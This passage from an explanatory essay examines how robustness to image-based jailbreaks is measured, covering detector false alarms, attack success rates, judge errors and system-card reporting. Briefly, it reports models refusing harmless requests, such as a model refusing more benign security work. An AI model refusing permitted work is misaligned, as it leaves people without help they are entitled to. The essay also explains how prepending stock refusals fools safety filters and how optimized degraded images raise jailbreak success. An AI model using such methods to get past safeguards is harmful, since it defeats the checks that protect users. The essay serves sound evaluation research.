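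|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not optimized | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 99, or about 1%, are correct. Some of the others might be for unoptimized harmful requests, which a defender may also want to catch. But if most images are harmless, most alarms will be for harmless images.

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate:

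| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 98.6% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 84.3% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 98.6% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 98.6% | 0.01% | 50% |

The share of correct alarms barely changes when the detection rate falls to 84.3%, as it did when attackers tried to evade SALO. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector must flag at most about one in 10,000 ordinary images.

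Published tests are rarely large enough to establish such a low rate. SALLIE's test set contained about 1,000 harmless inputs, counting both text and images. Even if a detector flagged none of 1,000 harmless inputs, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, only about 3% of alarms in this example would be correct.

False-alarm rates on difficult inputs can be much higher than 1%. Hu and colleagues set SALO's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest. They expect far fewer false alarms in ordinary use, because most users' requests are less ambiguous, but they didn't measure this. Jing's team tested four detectors on harmless questions containing alarming words. SelfGuard flagged 18% of the questions, and the other three flagged between 45% and 82%.

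A defender can reduce false alarms by checking inputs in stages. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a system that uses a filter requiring little compute to dismiss most harmless inputs, then runs more compute-intensive tests only on the rest. If a second check in the example above had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 97 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so roughly half would be correct.

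Real checks are unlikely to be that independent. A harmless picture of small, blurred text that includes alarming words could cause errors in a transcript filter, an embedding comparison and a detector of refusal signals at once.

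## Can attack success rates show which model is more robust?

Attack success rates can show large differences in how often models comply with harmful requests. Small differences are harder to interpret, because a rate also depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many attempts they allowed and how accurately the judge labeled each model's answers. Cisco's optimization results are especially hard to turn into a ranking, because either GPT-4o or Mistral looks most robust of the four models, depending on the measure.

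### One set of results, several rankings

With heavily blurred images, Claude's ASR rose by 28 points, more than any other model's, but its final rate was still the second lowest. These are Balakrishnan and Mendapara's results for that kind of image, with one calculation added:

| Heavy blur | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before | 0% | 0% | 52% | 44% |
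| ASR after | 10% | 28% | 72% | 54% |
| Change (points) | +10 | +28 | +20 | +10 |
| Change as a share of earlier failures | 10% | 28% | 42% | 18% |

Claude is the second most robust model by final rate and the least robust by change in percentage points. The last row shows the change divided by the share of requests that had failed before, since only those could become successes. By that measure, Claude is third and Mistral is last.

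The final rate measures how often an attacker succeeded with these 50 requests, and the change measures how much the optimization helped. A model can have a small change because most attacks on it already worked before the optimization.

Averages over the five kinds of image almost reverse the order:

| Average of five settings | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before | 0% | 0% | 69.6% | 56.4% |
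| ASR after | 9.2% | 14.8% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| Change (points) | +9.2 | +14.8 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Smallest and largest change | +2, +16 | +2, +28 | −12, +20 | −12, +14 |

Mistral has the highest final attack success rate and the smallest average change. That change is only +2 points because rises and falls canceled out. Ignoring direction, its rate moved by an average of 11.6 points, more than GPT-4o's. The +2 also depends on which kinds of image the researchers included. Without heavy blur, the average change would be −2.5 points.

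Rankings can change even without optimization. On the full set of 1,000 prompts, Mistral has a lower attack success rate than Qwen in 6-pixel type (15.0% against 23.9%) but a higher one in 8-pixel type (67.9% against 40.8%). Mistral's lower rate at the smaller size is probably due to poor reading. Among the 50 prompts chosen for the optimization experiment, Mistral misread 23 of the 28 that failed in 6-pixel type.

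### How the choice of prompts affects the comparison

GPT-4o and Claude both started with a 0% attack success rate because Cisco kept only prompts whose degraded images had failed against both models. The researchers then ranked these prompts by how readily they succeeded as clear images in 20-pixel type, and selected the top 50.

That second step favors requests that a model tends to comply with once it can read them. Such requests are unusual, at least for GPT-4o, which complied with only 77 of the full 1,000 prompts in 20-pixel type. Making the text readable again should therefore help an attacker more with the selected prompts than with typical ones.

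The selection lowered the baselines of GPT-4o and Claude to zero and raised those of the other two models. The table compares their ASR on all 1,000 prompts with their ASR on the selected 50, before any optimization:

| Image | Mistral, all | Mistral, selected | Qwen, all | Qwen, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel type | 15.0% | 44% | 23.9% | 54% |
| 8-pixel type | 67.9% | 88% | 40.8% | 68% |
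| Rotated | 39.9% | 78% | 18.2% | 40% |
| Triple degradation | 44.6% | 86% | 28.7% | 76% |
| Heavy blur | 26.7% | 52% | 25.2% | 44% |

On the full set, Claude averaged 5.0% over these five conditions and Mistral averaged 38.8%, a gap of about 34 points. On the selected prompts, the gap between the same two models was about 70 points.

The attack success rate (ASR) can also rise from a baseline of zero without any optimization. Suppose a model never complies with 80 of 100 requests and complies with each of the other 20 half the time. About 10 requests succeed on the first run. If a researcher keeps only the 90 that failed, the baseline is 0%, but the model still has a 50% chance of complying with each of 10 of them. Sending all 90 again produces about five successes, for an ASR of 5.6%.

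Only GPT-4o and Claude could gain in this way, because Cisco selected prompts for failures on those two models. Choosing the prompts on one run and measuring the baseline on another would fix this.

The rule made sense for Cisco's original question of whether optimization could make a failed attack succeed. Optimizing one image took about two and a half hours, so the 250 images would take around 625 hours if processed one at a time. Spending that time on requests that fail even as plain text would have revealed little. But a random sample of prompts would be better for ranking models, because it favors no model.

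### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for all similar patients. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful:

- The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence.
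- Each ASR must measure its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity.

Comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would break the first condition, no matter how many patients took part. To avoid the same kind of mistake with ASR, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about and what the attacker is allowed to do.

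Some published comparisons make the mistake of giving one attack more attempts than another. Chouldechova's team examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B succeeded 89% of the time and an older attack 31%. Huang and colleagues generated one answer to each request for the older attack and 392 for their own, then used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

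If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 392, that is 98%. The 89% and 31% therefore don't show which attack is more effective.

In their own tests on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made word choice more random. The more random settings lowered the success rate for many requests but gave others, which had almost never worked, a small chance of success, and that can produce at least one success over many attempts.

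The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of models. In this invented example, model A always complies with the same 20% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with any request:

| Attempts per request | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 12 | 20% | 22% |
| 50 | 20% | 64% |
| 392 | 20% | More than 99.9% |

Model B is safer if a service bans users after a few harmful requests, but model A is safer if attackers can keep trying. Readers can't tell which situation an attack success rate describes unless it is reported with the number of attempts.

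A comparison can also be invalid if the requests aren't clearly harmful, because a model that answers them reasonably appears unsafe and one that refuses too much appears robust. Chouldechova's team looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare attacks on eight models. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the team judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

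The same problem affects collections of harmful images. *Seeing the Threat* points out that two of them include requests for medical, legal and financial advice, such as a question about treating high blood pressure. In both collections, refusal is the expected response, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic allow answers with suitable warnings. Removing these requests lowered the measured success rates.

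### How errors by the judge change the rate

Even with identical requests and attempts, the judge can create a difference between models. Two rates describe its errors:

- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of real failures that the judge labels as successes.

If *a* is the true success rate, the ASR that researchers should expect to measure is:

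E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose the model really complies with 80% of requests and the judge's FPR is 0.10. The measured rate then depends on the TPR:

- With a TPR of 0.95, it is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.78.
- With a TPR of 0.85, it is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.70.

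The measured ASR falls by eight points even though the model complies just as often as before. Optimization could cause this if it changed the style of the answers, for example by making the model add more warnings, so that the judge missed more of the successes.

If the true attack success rate stayed at 80%, the judge's true positive rate would have to drop by 15 points to produce Mistral's 12-point fall under triple degradation. That is possible, but it isn't the most natural explanation, because Cisco counted six more explicit refusals after optimization. The judge would have had to misclassify harmful answers as refusals, not just as weak or incomplete answers.

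False positives matter more at low success rates. If a model really complies with 2% of requests, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10 will label about 12% as successes, most of them wrongly.

Researchers who know both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two cases above, this gives 0.68/0.85 and 0.60/0.75, both equal to 0.80. The correction works poorly when the judge is weak. If the TPR is 0.60 and the FPR is 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

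Reporting the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to make attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The judge makes mistakes equally often on both models, but more of its mistakes on the second are false positives.

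There is evidence that judges treat models differently. Chouldechova's team cites a case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, an error that was rare with other models. The team also cites research showing that AI judges can favor their own answers. In Cisco's experiments, GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the four models tested, so its error rates could differ for its own answers. This could raise or lower its measured ASR.

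Judge error can't plausibly explain every gap, though. With clear 20-pixel images, Mistral's ASR was 73.8% and GPT-4o's was 7.7%. If the two models complied equally often, and the judge correctly labeled at least half of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, the true rate for both would be at most 15.4%. The judge would then have to label at least 69% of the failed attacks on Mistral as successes to produce an ASR of 73.8%. It is much more likely that Mistral complied with more of these prompts.

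The gap between GPT-4o (7.7%) and Claude (16.4%) in the same test is weaker evidence of a real difference. If both models really complied with about 8% of the requests, the gap could appear because the judge's false positive rate differed by around nine or ten points between them. Cisco didn't publish the judge's error rates for each model.

### How accurate are AI judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four AI judges with people's ratings of answers from four open models. The researchers used five kinds of attack and collected 6,642 human labels. For the main test, they balanced the harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On answers to unaltered harmful requests, one judge was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 27B. A judge whose accuracy varies this much between models can't rank them reliably.

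Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. In most cases, the remaining judge was right on at most 30% of the answers that all the others had mislabeled. Adjusting the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't help either.

However, the researchers asked people to label only answers that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, so the judges' accuracy on all answers would probably be much higher than a coin flip. We also can't infer much from the study about the size of the errors in Cisco's experiment, because it tested specialized judges, not GPT-4o with detailed instructions.

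The study's share of false alarms is also unclear. By its counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful, but the paper gives the percentage as 78%. It also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which fits the lower figure. If 22% is correct, removing the false alarms would lower a measured ASR of 50% to 11%. This correction would still miss any harmful answers that the first judge didn't flag.

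An apology can mislead a judge in the other direction. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied safety filters, which researchers also use as judges. One set of training data contained 21,286 responses to harmful requests. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A filter trained on such data could learn to label an answer safe because it is worded like a refusal.

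The researchers added a stock refusal to answers that were otherwise unchanged and still harmful. As a control, they added neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France. The table shows how often at least one of three refusals, or at least one of three control sentences, changed the filter's verdict from harmful to harmless:

| Filter | Refusal added | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|
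| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The two Nemotron filters were trained on data with more varied safe answers, which may be why refusals affected them barely more than neutral sentences did.

WildGuard originally caught about 67% of the harmful answers. With the most effective refusal added to all of them, it would catch only about 30%. In the earlier example with a true success rate of 80% and an FPR of 0.10, this would reduce the measured ASR from 56% to 26%.

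Judge errors can also distort refusal counts. At least one of the three phrases made WildGuard relabel 51.5% of the harmful answers as refusals. If an optimized image made a model apologize before answering, such a judge could count the answer as a new refusal. Feng and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, so there is no direct evidence that this happened with Mistral. Someone could check quickly by reading Mistral's seven refusals.

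A defective judge can also make two models that behave alike appear to differ in robustness. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave seven open models 250 harmful prompts each. They first used a program that searched for refusal phrases and counted very short answers as refusals. This method gave an ASR of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When an AI model judged the content of the answers instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

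Much of the original gap arose because the program recognized refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. Removing them from the successes lowers the model's attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%. The program also counted many answers as successes when the model had failed to decode a garbled request.

The newer judge may also be wrong. Niloy and Rahaman haven't validated it against human labels, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, received only the first 500 characters of each answer and was also one of the seven models tested. The experiment shows convincingly that the first ranking was wrong, but it doesn't establish that the second is correct.

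### Where do partial answers belong?

Judges can also disagree without making a mistake, because some answers are neither full compliance nor refusals. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of response that OpenAI teaches its newer models to choose from:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational details, when the subject is restricted but not forbidden
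- a refusal with a short explanation and an offer of safer help

The test in OpenAI's policy is whether an answer would make a harmful act meaningfully easier. A broad overview of common car theft methods is acceptable under that policy, but detailed instructions are not. Under Cisco's broader definition of a successful attack, the same overview could count as one.

An invented comparison of two models on 100 harmful requests shows what this does to a ranking:

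| Answers | Model trained to give partial answers | Model trained to comply or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details | 5 | 15 |
| General guidance only | 40 | 0 |
| Refusal | 55 | 85 |
| **ASR if any useful information counts** | **45%** | **15%** |
| **ASR if only dangerous details count** | **5%** | **15%** |

The first model gives dangerous details a third as often as the second, but its attack success rate is three times as high under the broad definition. GPT-4o predates this training, so the problem matters more for newer models than for Cisco's results.

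Niloy and Rahaman's results contain a real example. Their AI judge distinguished between harmful answers and partially harmful ones, which had heavy warnings or lacked detail:

| Model | ASR, phrase search | ASR, harmful or partially harmful | ASR, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
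| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Across all models, about nine tenths of the successes in the middle column are partially harmful answers. Phi-4 has the third-lowest success rate if these answers count and the second-highest if they don't, although the latter rate, 2.8%, represents only seven answers. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in another. Only Mistral-7B has reasonably consistent results across the columns, and they are poor.

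With images, answers that miss the point create a further problem. *Seeing the Threat* tested four open VLMs on four collections of harmful requests. Its judge, a smaller version of GPT-4o, separated refusals from answers that failed to engage with the request:

| Model | Refused, at least in part | Did not follow the request | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 42% | 1% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39% | 1% | 59% |
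| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 15% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20% | 76% | 4% |

Some studies count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. By that rule, Llama would have an attack success rate of 80%, the highest of the four models, although it complied with only 4% of the requests. Many of its answers were the same misplaced objections about personal identity that it gave when asked to transcribe text, so the 4% figure doesn't show that Llama was good at recognizing harm.

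Someone could reasonably call such an objection a refusal, since the model declined to do the task. The judge's instructions prioritized "did not follow" when several categories applied, so the judge may not have counted such answers as refusals. Separate counts are more informative than a single ASR, but only if the report defines the categories and explains how the judge handled overlaps.

### What should a fair comparison report?

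To let readers judge which model is more robust, a report on optimized images would need to include:

- separate counts of harmful compliance, safe partial answers, refusals, readability failures and other failures, with blocks by a filter listed on their own
- the outcome for each request before and after optimization
- the same results for harmless requests, including borderline ones
- the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, measured separately for original and optimized images
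- how the researchers chose the requests, how many attempts they allowed and which safeguards were active

The separate counts would show whether a low ASR comes from safety training or from misreading the prompts. The harmless requests would identify models that refuse too much, which ASR alone can't do because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0% even though it has no practical use.

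Outcomes for individual requests fit in a small table. This one uses Cisco's totals for Mistral under triple degradation, but the numbers inside it are invented:

| Before optimization | Complied after | Refused after | Other failure after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 36 | 6 | 1 | 43 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other failure | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total after** | **37** | **7** | **6** | **50** |

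If these were the real results, a reader could see that six requests went from compliance to refusal. Researchers would need a similar table for the control with random changes, which is missing.

Measuring the judge's errors takes more work. To estimate a TPR of about 0.90 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to check roughly 140 answers that really are harmful. To estimate an FPR of about 0.10 with the same precision, they would have to check roughly 140 harmless answers. The sample has to include answers the judge did not flag as well as ones it did, or it will leave out the successful attacks that the judge missed.

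For a model that rarely complies, 140 harmful answers may be hard to find. GPT-4o's optimized images produced only 23 successes across all five settings. When there are too few, researchers can still estimate the FPR, which matters most when the true success rate is low, and state that the TPR is uncertain.

### How do AI companies report robustness?

AI companies publish safety results in system cards. The newest ones cover models with several layers of protection, so success rates need to be reported with the layers that were active. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while approved organizations can apply to use Mythos. Fable's filters might block an attack that reaches the underlying model in Mythos. Anthropic ran its standard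 safety tests for the previous version on Mythos 5.1, so those results don't necessarily describe what a Fable user would experience.

GPT-6.2 Astra is an even clearer example, because the same test could have made it look either very weak or completely robust, depending on the configuration. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organization tested several configurations before release, including whether they would refuse requests related to evading biological screening. An early version with the filters turned off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. All versions with the full set of safeguards refused the task throughout.

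The cards for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 also cover several kinds of robustness. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's card discusses resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) separately from the training itself. Anthropic's card has one section on safeguards and harmlessness and another on the safety of agents, which includes malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model before GPT-6.2, likewise separates fixed jailbreak tests from attacks that unfold over a conversation. Separating them is useful because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. It also means a reader can't compare two companies by taking one robustness figure from each card.

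Some headline figures are still single rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests each model didn't refuse (8.5% and 41%) could include safe partial answers and misunderstandings as well as harmful compliance. Readers also can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether GPT-6 Astra refused legitimate security work more often.

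Showing which model is more robust also requires a control with harmless requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results of this kind. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic found a tradeoff in Claude Sonnet 5 that results on malicious requests alone would not have shown. In cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

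Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI used a method that comes close to what a fair comparison needs. They took about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, generated four answers to each and classified the prompts as harmless, malicious or ambiguous. They rated every answer for safety, then rated only the safe ones for helpfulness. This separates a useful partial answer from a bare refusal, even though both count as safe. A version for typographic images would also have to record whether the model could read the text, since a model that couldn't might give a safe answer about something unrelated.
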